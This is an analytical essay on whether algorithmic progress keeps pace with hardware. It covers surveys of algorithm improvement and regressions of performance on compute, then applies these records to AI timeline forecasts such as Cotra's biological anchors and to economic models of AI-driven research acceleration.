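In 2013 Robin Hanson read a draft of Grace's survey and noticed that algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate well within a factor of two of the hardware rate. He thought this needed an explanation, because chips come from huge, closely coordinated companies with their own research departments, while algorithms come mostly from many small groups that copy one another and concentrate on their own problems.

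Algorithms and hardware often seem to contribute equally partly because of which problems people chose to report and how loosely they used the word "equal". The rest is probably because faster machines make good algorithms easier to find and more worth using.

### How equal are they?

If algorithms improve between half and twice as fast as hardware, they could account for anywhere from a third to two-thirds of total progress on a log scale, so the claim that the two contribute equally covers a wide range of splits.

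Hanson and Grace both drew on examples from physics and scientific computing. Hanson quoted gains for sparse linear systems (large sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero) and for the N-body problem (working out how many objects move under one another's gravity). The table adds three cases from earlier sections:

| Task | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithmic share |
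|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear systems | 25 years | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 60% |
| N-body problem | 30 years | 10 million | 10 billion | 59% |
| Models of magnetic materials | 1970–1995 | 1,000 | 10 million | 70% |
| Production-planning linear program | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 61% |
| Factoring a 240-digit number | since the 2009 record | 1.25–1.67 | 3–4 | 68–86% |

Algorithms contributed more than half of the progress in every row, whereas Grace's overall range gives them between a third and a half. The two contributions often seem equal because both kinds of progress are exponential and, by coincidence, their rates are seldom very far apart.

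The factoring row compares only two records. Over the longer period that Grace examined, processor time per record rose about ten-thousandfold. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would become about a thousand times faster over twenty years, so the teams must also have used about ten times as much machine time.

### Did people choose the fast-moving problems?

People tend to report the problems on which progress has been impressive, so Grace advised treating many of her estimates as optimistic. She trusted competitions more than collections assembled afterwards, and preferred problems that researchers had chosen before anyone made progress on them.

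To avoid this bias, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took their problems from textbooks. They objected that the US President's council had based its claim about "many areas" on linear solvers alone. They used the courses of 20 leading computer science departments to pick 11 subfields, then chose one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. From these 57 books and more than 1,137 research papers, they identified 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

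They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the highest total. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed a method whose steps grew as the cube of the list's length, *n*. Within two years he and Michael Shamos had reduced this to *n*² and then *n* log *n*, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane reduced it to *n*. For a list of a million numbers, these improvements together cut the number of steps by a factor of about a trillion.

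Such improvements were rare. Just under half of the families showed little or no progress, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. The comparison with hardware, for the 110 families with comparable formulas, depended on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
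|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems of more than about a trillion items. A large cluster of families made almost no progress, and a smaller one made enormous progress. If algorithms naturally kept pace with hardware, most families would have improved at close to the hardware rate.

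Selection could make algorithms and hardware appear to contribute equally. If a problem's algorithms never improved, there is no speedup to report. If a problem moved from an exponential to a polynomial method, there is often no measured speedup either, because the old method could never have finished. The remaining problems, such as chess and linear programming, are those that both old and new programs can handle and that people keep competing on.

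The survey, however, measures progress very differently from the tests in earlier sections. Sherry and Thompson gave no credit for replacing one exponential algorithm with another, since both are hopeless on large problems in the worst case. By that rule, the gains of SAT and integer-programming solvers would not count, because their worst cases remain exponential. They also excluded savings in memory, parallel methods and approximate answers. On the other hand, they ignored constant factors, which could overstate progress because a large constant can make a theoretically faster algorithm useless. Some matrix-multiplication methods descended from a 1990 algorithm have such large constants that nobody seems to have implemented them. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants for 65 percent of the families and found that they made little difference on average.

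Textbooks may also favor problems with little room left for better algorithms. Researchers have shown that about half of these problems already have an algorithm that can't be improved in the sense Sherry and Thompson used.

Approximate algorithms seem to supply the missing progress for only a minority of problems. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) examined 118 problems from the same kind of list and found that approximation had brought a significant improvement for only about a fifth of them. Some gains were huge. Finding the exact shortest route through 85,900 stops, a travelling-salesman problem, took 136 processor-years, while an approximate method that guarantees a route at most 1.5 times the shortest can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. But 85 to 90 percent of the problems gained no noticeable speed from approximation, whatever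 error the researchers allowed. Progress from approximate algorithms is therefore uneven in the same way as progress from exact ones, with a few huge gains and many problems that hardly changed.

Selection explains why algorithms and hardware do not always contribute equally, but it explains less well why people who kept working on chess, SAT or linear programming found gains roughly as large as those from hardware.

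### Computing power in five fields

Another approach is to ask how much of a field's progress more compute can account for. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and compute in five fields. The records cover chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Go programs since 1990, US temperature forecasts since the 1970s, results from the CASP contest in predicting the folded shapes of proteins, and BP's success rate in drilling exploratory offshore wells.

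For each field they fitted a straight line

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

so *b* is the gain that goes with ten times as much compute. The last column is the percentage of the variation in performance that the line accounts for:

| Field | Observations | Growth in compute per year | Gain with tenfold compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% |
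| Go | 104 | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | about 50% | error lower by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 145% | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 70% | 43 percentage points | 85% |

For forecasts four to seven days ahead, compute explained 73 to 92 percent. The results in all five fields fit a pattern in which compute must grow exponentially for performance to rise linearly.

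The weather models show why. Halving the distance between the points at which a model represents the atmosphere, in all three dimensions, takes about eight times as much computation. Europe's main forecasting centre reduced its spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by that rule would take more than 10,000 times as much computation. Over a similar period, the error in US three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

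The pattern depends on the units, as with the odds of winning in chess. Thompson and colleagues also measured the percentage gain in performance from a given percentage gain in compute. By their estimate, doubling the compute raises the Elo rating in chess and Go by about 3.5 percent. That percentage has little meaning because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

Compute in these records is the total that people used, so it reflects higher spending as well as better machines. The compute behind Go programs nearly doubled every year, about twice as fast as Moore's Law. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of Go systems reached a peak in 2008, when MoGo ran on a supercomputer, and a higher one in 2016 with AlphaGo. The cost of chess systems peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997, and then fell.

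### Can the regression separate compute from time?

The equation contains compute but not the date. If algorithms improved steadily while compute grew, the coefficient on compute would include much of their contribution. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points by itself, that better algorithms add *c* points a year, and that compute grows by *g* powers of ten a year. A straight line through the data would then have a slope of *b* + *c*/*g*, and could fit perfectly even if most of the gain came from algorithms.

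In chess, ratings rose by 37.6 points and compute by 0.14 powers of ten a year, so dividing one trend by the other gives about 269 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The regression gave 242. For three-day forecasts, the same division gives 0.35°F, and the regression gave 0.33°F. Both regression results are close to what two steady trends would produce, whatever caused the trends.

One could add the year to the equation, but compute and the year rise together so closely that it would be hard to tell their effects apart. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give a rule of thumb for this problem. If two explanatory variables have a correlation of *ρ*, then for the purpose of separating their effects the data are worth only 1 − *ρ*² times as many observations. Thompson and colleagues report how well the year predicts log compute, so the rule can be applied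 roughly to their data. Their supplement also contains a stricter test, which compares changes in performance with changes in compute:

| Field | Variation in log compute explained by the year | Observations after the correction | Gain with tenfold compute, from changes | Variation in changes explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | about 4 | 93 Elo points | 3% |
| Go | 74% | about 27 | 209 Elo points | 24% |
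| Temperature three days ahead | 98% | less than 1 | 0.21°F | 37% |
| Protein folding | 16% | about 4 | 7.5 points | 95% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 94% | about 2 | 22 percentage points | 18% |

Only Go has enough independent variation to give much confidence in the estimate, which holds up fairly well. The chess estimate falls by more than half and has a standard error of 55 points, so it is statistically significant only by a loose standard. Forecasts for four or more days ahead show no significant relationship between the changes. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test may be too strict, because programmers need time to make full use of a new machine.

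The oil result looks doubtful for another reason. The study estimates that, with compute held fixed, drilling success fell by 14 percentage points a year as companies used up the easier sites. At the estimated rate, growth in BP's compute added only about ten points a year. BP's success rate would then have fallen by about four points a year, or 80 points over two decades, which is hard to believe. Large estimates with opposite signs are common when two variables move together. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies, but left out ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its figures seemed unreliable.

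Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on experiments by engineers in each field. For example, forecasters can test how much a machine twice as fast would help by running a calculation for two hours instead of one. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems, presumably because they expected better results.

Such experiments can show how much compute helps when the program stays the same. In protein folding, Thompson and colleagues found usable compute figures in only five of about 200 papers, so they added a test in which the Rosetta@home project ran its own program with increasing amounts of compute. On the hardest proteins, their fitted line gives a gain of 0.3 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 6.7 points when they compared different programs. (Their text puts the gain at 3 percent, but even three full points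 would be less than half of 6.7.) Most of the difference between programs therefore probably came from better methods that also used more compute, including DeepMind's AlphaFold systems.

The corresponding evidence in chess fits the regression better. A gain of 242 points for ten times the compute is 73 points per doubling, close to the 77 implied by Ken Thompson's experiments with BELLE. At 77 points per doubling, the growth in compute would account for nearly all of the 37.6 points a year. At the 50 to 60 points per doubling that Grace used, it would account for 23 to 28 points, or about 62 to 74 percent.

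The range of 49 to 94 percent is therefore better read as the share of progress that accompanied growth in compute. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This does not explain why the algorithms changed at the same time.

### Better hardware makes old ideas useful

Some algorithms are worth using only on large problems, a possibility Hanson added to his post after publishing it. People may know of a better algorithm for years before machines are fast enough to justify its overhead.

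This alone can make algorithmic progress track hardware progress. In the earlier example, the advantage of the 100*n*² algorithm over the *n*³ one grew tenfold with each hundredfold rise in compute. On a log scale, the measured gain from algorithms is then half the gain from hardware, even though nobody has invented anything new.

More generally, if the steps grow as *n*^*p* for the old algorithm and *n*^*q* for the new one, the ratio of the two gains on a log scale is (*p* − *q*)/*q*:

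| Old algorithm | New algorithm | Algorithmic gain relative to hardware gain |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | *n*² | 50% |
| *n*² | *n* | 100% |
| *n*³ | *n* | 200% |

The first two rows happen to match the ends of Grace's range. Her figures may not have arisen in this way, but common kinds of improvement would give ratios near one even if algorithms and hardware advanced at unrelated rates. The survey of textbook algorithms fits this account, since the median improvement was 6 percent a year for problems of a thousand items and 28 percent for problems of a billion.

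Some algorithmic gains depend partly on better hardware. Commercial solvers did not widely use Gomory's cutting planes until about forty years after their invention, and faster machines were one of the reasons they became practical. In language models, much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears only in large training runs.

But some of the gain in SAT solving and chess came from new ideas that would have helped immediately. The best modern SAT solver beat the best old one even on the 1999 computer, and Stockfish 8 played far better on simulated 1990s hardware than the programs of the time. If all the gain had come from ideas that needed faster hardware, the modern programs would have had little or no advantage on old machines.

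### Programmers tune for the machines they have

Developers test their programs on current computers and keep the changes that help on those machines. A program can therefore improve for years on new machines without improving much on old ones, as MapleSat's uneven results in the SAT test suggest. Christiano wanted to separate this adaptation to new hardware from better chess software.

Tuning makes the two kinds of progress look linked because each new generation of hardware gives programmers new adjustments to make. Tuning probably explains a good deal of the interaction in tests on old and new machines, but it cannot explain improvements such as Kadane's algorithm, which save steps on any computer.

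### More compute allows more experiments

Hanson preferred the explanation that faster machines let programmers test more of their ideas. Stockfish's network of volunteer testers is the clearest case, and Yu and colleagues' AI agents also relied on heavy testing to improve SAT solvers.

Hanson's theory led him to predict that algorithms that do one thing at a time would improve more slowly, because the speed of a single processor core was no longer rising as fast. Parallel algorithms would keep up their earlier pace, because machines were still gaining cores. The evidence since then is mixed. Linear-programming algorithms, which are often hard to run in parallel, improved much more slowly after 2004. The gain that Koch and colleagues measured for integer programming was also much slower than Bixby's earlier rate, though they tested different problems. But Gurobi's integer-programming solver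 became 43 times faster in about eight years, by its developers' figures.

The prediction also doesn't account for developers using thousands of cores to test a program that runs on one, as with Stockfish. If they can spread their tests over many machines, slower progress in single-core speed need not slow the improvement of single-core programs.

### Research effort grows alongside both

Hardware and algorithms could also advance together because the number of people working on each has grown. Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

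growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is efficiency, for example the number of problems a program solves with a given amount of compute, and *I* is research effort. The constant *θ* sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and *β* measures how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises.

If effort grows at a steady rate *g*ᵢ, efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate too. The growth rate of *A* can stay constant only if the rise in *I*^*λ* exactly offsets the fall in *A*^(−*β*), so *λ* × *g*ᵢ must equal *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Efficiency then grows at the rate

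(*λ*/*β*) × *g*ᵢ

The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research effort. In the long run, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Hardware and algorithms could therefore both improve exponentially if research effort in both fields grew exponentially. But their rates need not be similar, because *r* and the growth in effort may both differ between fields.

The values of *r* for hardware and software probably do differ. By one estimate, keeping transistor density doubling every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that rise took about 45 years, effort grew by a little under 7 percent a year, and *r* for chips is about five. For chess software, Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, effort on chess programs would have to grow by about 52 percent a year to match Moore's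 Law. If software and hardware have progressed at similar rates, it is because effort in software has grown much faster, at least by this measure.

The chess estimate draws on frequent updates to Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues converted each update's measured Elo gain into an equivalent increase in compute. They measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers' machines ran, which depends on both developers' ideas and the supply of computers. The estimate therefore cannot separate growth in research effort from growth in the compute available for experiments.

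Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports median estimates of *r* above one for the other four software fields, which are image recognition, reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), SAT solving and linear programming. None of the four estimates is significantly different from one. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each field, and they measured effort by the number of people who had written relevant papers. The SAT and linear-programming figures also depend on the choices of problems and machines in the tests by Fichte and colleagues and by Koch and colleagues.

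Estimates of the returns to research depend on whom one counts as a researcher. For chess engines, one could count only the few people working on the leading programs, or everyone working on programs that play games. In a new field the narrow count usually grows faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and this lowers the estimated returns. Erdil and colleagues often could not show from the data that a chosen measure of effort predicted progress better than ignoring effort. Effort, compute and efficiency all tend to rise smoothly, so any of them can seem to explain the others.

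Epoch AI also took the similar historical rates of hardware and software progress as a sign that the two depend on each other, and warned that software research might be harder without better hardware. The records cannot show how much harder, because no field with good data had a long period in which researchers kept working with a fixed supply of compute.

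## Can these records be extrapolated to general capability?

The records are a fair guide to how quickly the computation needed for an existing ability will fall, but a weak guide to when computers will gain an ability that no system has yet had. Forecasters of advanced AI have still needed a figure for algorithmic progress. In the best-known forecast, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra relied on the halving times reported by Grace and by Hernandez and Brown, and assumed a rate about a quarter as fast as the one researchers have since measured for language models.

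### The premises

To extrapolate, a forecaster divides the compute that today's methods would need for a system with general abilities by the expected gains in algorithmic efficiency, and finds the year in which somebody could afford the result. The calculation depends on these premises:

- Researchers have measured correctly how fast the compute needed for some task fell.
- The new ability is a fixed target, which today's methods would reach with some finite amount of compute.
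- The rate will stay about the same for as long as the forecast runs.
- The rate measured for chess, image classification or text prediction also applies to a system that nobody has built.

Even the rate for a single field is uncertain, and differences in the rate compound. The published version of the study by Ho and colleagues estimates a halving time of eight months for language models, with a 90 percent range of about 2 to 22 months. Over ten years, a halving time of eight months would reduce the compute required about 33,000-fold, while one of 22 months would reduce it about 44-fold.

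By Jones's equation, efficiency improves at a constant rate only if research effort keeps growing, so a thirty-year forecast at a constant rate assumes thirty years of growth in people and money. If part of the gain appears only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the forecast also assumes growth in compute.

### How Cotra used the halving times

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft circulated for comment, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on the risks of AI.

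She based her guesses about compute on biology. One was the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, and another was the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Three assumed a neural network that computes about as fast as the brain, and differed in how much experience it needs before it can tell whether a change has helped. The last assumed a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She gave each guess, or anchor, its own allowance for better algorithms:

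| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Halving time from better algorithms | Largest total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short experience | 10³¹ | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium experience | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long experience | 10³⁸ | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
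| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

She assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor was too low. After allowing for cheaper chips and higher spending, she got a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to Epoch AI, her distribution gave about an 8 percent chance of a transformative model before 2030 and 78 percent before 2100.

Ajeya Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the Bio Anchors model, in a section Scott Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown, who had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months and cited a halving time of 13 months for integer programming.

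The only other systematic attempt Cotra knew of was Grace's survey, which she chose not to examine in detail. Grace had written most of it before the deep-learning boom and covered few machine-learning tasks, and Cotra found it hard to convert the results into a fall in compute for a fixed task. She relied instead on Christiano, one of her technical advisors, who thought Grace's results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. This roughly matches Grace's data for integer programming and SAT, which imply halving times of about 12 and 40 months.

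Cotra then lengthened the halving times, because she thought both sources might overstate progress toward a transformative model. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, such as ImageNet. They could not work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one, so progress would have to come from improvements on other tasks that carried over. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement, in which case halving its training compute would take longer than halving that of a model for any one of them. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to shorten the times instead.

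### The assumed rate and the measured rates

Later estimates are much faster:

| Estimate | Halving time | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's survey, as Christiano read it | 13–36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classification | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | 24–42 months | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
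| Epoch AI's newsletter, all of training | about 4 months | about tenfold |

Using a 2025 review by John Crox, Alexander compares the 1.3-fold annual progress that Cotra assumed with the 3-fold that Epoch AI measured. On a log scale, the measured rate is about four times the assumed one. Cotra lengthened Hernandez and Brown's halving times, which explains roughly a third of the gap, since their unadjusted figure would have given 1.7-fold. The rest is the difference between Hernandez and Brown's result and later language-model estimates.

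The medium-experience anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ operations, about 300 billion times the roughly 10²³ that GPT-3 took to train in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the total Alexander gives for the older forecasts, closing this gap takes about 21 years. Raising only the algorithmic rate to threefold a year cuts this to about 12 years, and using Epoch AI's figures for chips and spending as well cuts it to about 11. Even the slowest version gives an earlier date than Cotra's because this simple calculation leaves out her limits on spending and algorithmic gains.

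Alexander argues that the mistake arose because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target with little room left for improvement, and that progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier. The evidence for this is weaker than he suggests, because Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives fast progress even at roughly AlexNet's accuracy. Their wide margin of error also includes Hernandez and Brown's figure, so the mistake may instead have come from an imprecise measurement in Cotra's main source.

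Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress may also have been too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. For two of her anchors, Cotra capped the savings at 100-fold for the rest of the century. But GPT-2 is a much easier target than a transformative model, and the compute needed for the harder target may not have fallen by the same factor.

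A faster rate does not confirm the rest of the forecast. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030, which Alexander thinks fits current opinion. Nobody can yet check that date, and someone could have reached it in 2020 with different inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thought Cotra's compute requirements were too high, recalls adjusting her spreadsheet that year and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, its users don't admit that they start from an intuition and choose parameters to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

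Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the method. If training one huge network would eventually work, the date when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, because people may find a cheaper way first. Underestimating algorithmic progress makes this bound later than necessary, but still valid. The same error makes a central estimate wrong, and that estimate is what readers mostly remembered.

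### Old abilities and new ones

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in an essay of December 2021. His objection, applied to algorithms, is that a decline in the compute needed for an old task is little help in predicting when a new ability will arrive. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, but that decline could be measured only once AlexNet existed. People could build aeroplanes by 1920 but not in 1900, and this change did not come from doing an existing task more efficiently. He expected AI to change in ways that no allowance for algorithmic progress would capture.

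A defender of Cotra can answer that a new invention is always a more efficient way of doing something already possible in principle, so her allowance covers it. Alexander mocked this answer in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) with an imaginary Victorian scientist who says that one could always reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, so he only needs more efficient ships.

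In the SAT records, twenty years of faster hardware did not help Knuth's plain DPLL program, so a forecaster who assumed in 1999 that DPLL could solve the harder problems with a feasible increase in compute would have been wrong.

Christiano answered the objection with his chess comparison, in which the importance of algorithms depends on the level of play. The comparison is a good answer to his own question of how far a project with better software could get ahead of its rivals. But it leaves Yudkowsky's objection mostly unanswered, because it also shows that the compute needed to reach an old level of play is a poor guide to the compute a new level would have needed.

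Another participant in the exchange accepted Christiano's point that much software progress consists of adapting to larger machines, but argued that software might still change the hardware needed for general intelligence by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and far less predictably than hardware improves. The chess data could not rule this out, because nobody knows how far today's algorithms are from the best ones for general intelligence.

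Alexander judged in 2026 that the shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened. Scaling laws had mostly held, except for a notable jump around 2024, when developers began giving models more compute while they answer. But he credited Yudkowsky with a different argument, that if deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then, so the true date was likely to be earlier than Cotra's either way.

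### Are the well-measured fields typical?

One reader of Christiano's chess proposal objected that chess has a long, steady record because progress in it was slow and consistent, so choosing it for that record assumes the conclusion. The reader wrote that in some other fields a single paper had cut the compute required by twenty orders of magnitude, while in others nearly all the gains had come from hardware. The reader considered the chess result useless unless one could say where advanced AI belonged on that spectrum.

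Christiano agreed that board games are unusual in that there was an obvious simple program to write, so progress started early. He knew of very few enormous one-step gains on problems that people already cared about. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess, SAT solving, image classification and factoring more than multiplication, where he saw little left to discover. He added that someone who studied several fields would make better predictions than someone who dismissed each as unrepresentative.

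Evidence from several fields is better than evidence from one, but adding more fields of the same kind doesn't remove the selection bias. Grace, like Hernandez and Brown and most later researchers, could study only tasks with a clear score that both old and new programs could attempt. Sherry and Thompson came closest to an unselected sample, but rates of improvement varied so much among their algorithm families that a forecaster would have very little idea what rate to expect.

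Language models have since reduced this problem, because their record comes from the systems that forecasters now expect to become more general. Forecasters still have to work out how better text prediction translates into wider ability. Even the fastest measured rate of progress, which MIRI found for catching up with an existing model, helps predict how soon rivals will copy an ability but is little help in predicting when a model will first have it.

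### If AI systems improve the algorithms

All these rates come from periods in which people did nearly all the research. If AI systems did the research instead, better algorithms would produce better researchers, and progress could be much faster than it was in those periods.

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research they do. Progress then speeds up if *r*, the return to research effort, is above one, and slows if *r* is below one. Estimates of *r* for chess and the other fields fall on both sides of one.

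Cunningham and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which AI does only part of the work. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", which people define in conflicting ways, and ask when there would be a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. In their models, an intelligence explosion may not follow once machines can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it unquestionably would, because new ideas can become harder to find.

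Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that raising an input by 1 percent raises the output by 0.5 percent. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They set the last term to 6.5 because the index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. They estimate *r* by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about one. The remaining term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

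Each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. That extra effort improves the algorithms by about 15 percent, which is enough to add the next point.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around early 2025 had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

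Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent a point. These gains are in people's own work, but research also depends on experiments and computing power. They therefore conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

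This result depends on averaging the gain over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, each of those points would have been worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. There are signs that AI's contribution has recently accelerated. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for its 2025 models. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

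It is also sensitive to *r*, which is where the older records come back in. Erdil and colleagues gave 90 percent ranges for four fields besides chess. The last column shows the effect per ECI point that each value would require, if everything else in the calibration stayed the same:

| Field | Return to research effort (*r*) | Required elasticity of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.19 |
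| Image recognition | 0.82–2.42 | 0.19–0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 | 0.34–0.04 |
| SAT solving | 1.28–6.90 | 0.12–0.02 |
| Linear programming | 0.25–3.10 | 0.63–0.05 |

With the estimated effect of about 0.09, the feedback would sustain itself if *r* were above roughly 1.8. All four ranges include values above 1.8, and all but the SAT range also include values below one. Other modellers have adopted a figure from these fields. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as its default and allows for about tenfold uncertainty in a related parameter.

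Cunningham and colleagues estimated *r* by dividing growth rates, which may also give the wrong value. Erdil and colleagues warned that this method probably overstates the return substantially for chess. An overstated *r* would make a self-sustaining loop less likely than the calibration implies. The choice of algorithmic rate could have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold yearly rate for pretraining, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly saving for a given capability at possibly tenfold or more. At a tenfold rate, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 0.07, just below the estimated effect of 0.09. The broader rate arguably matches an index of benchmark scores better, but is much less certain.

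Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They found none of the arguments for a slowdown overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The calibration leaves out the extra income from more capable systems, which their developers can spend on chips, making an acceleration easier. In the short run, the bottlenecks may matter more. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until somebody improved the other process.

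Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot helping with an apple harvest, because people often observe that agents find only the low-hanging fruit. One way to test this is the contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, with only small contributions from AI agents. METR estimated that each one-percent speedup took people about 16 hours of work, including time spent on failed ideas. At that average, the full speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years.

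Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithm quality and *T* is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising *A* to 1,000 has no effect unless *T* also rises. In that case, automated research could produce excellent algorithms without increasing capability, because there would be too few chips to use them.

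Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale, are consistent with this. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale, as programmers of the old chess computers had to.
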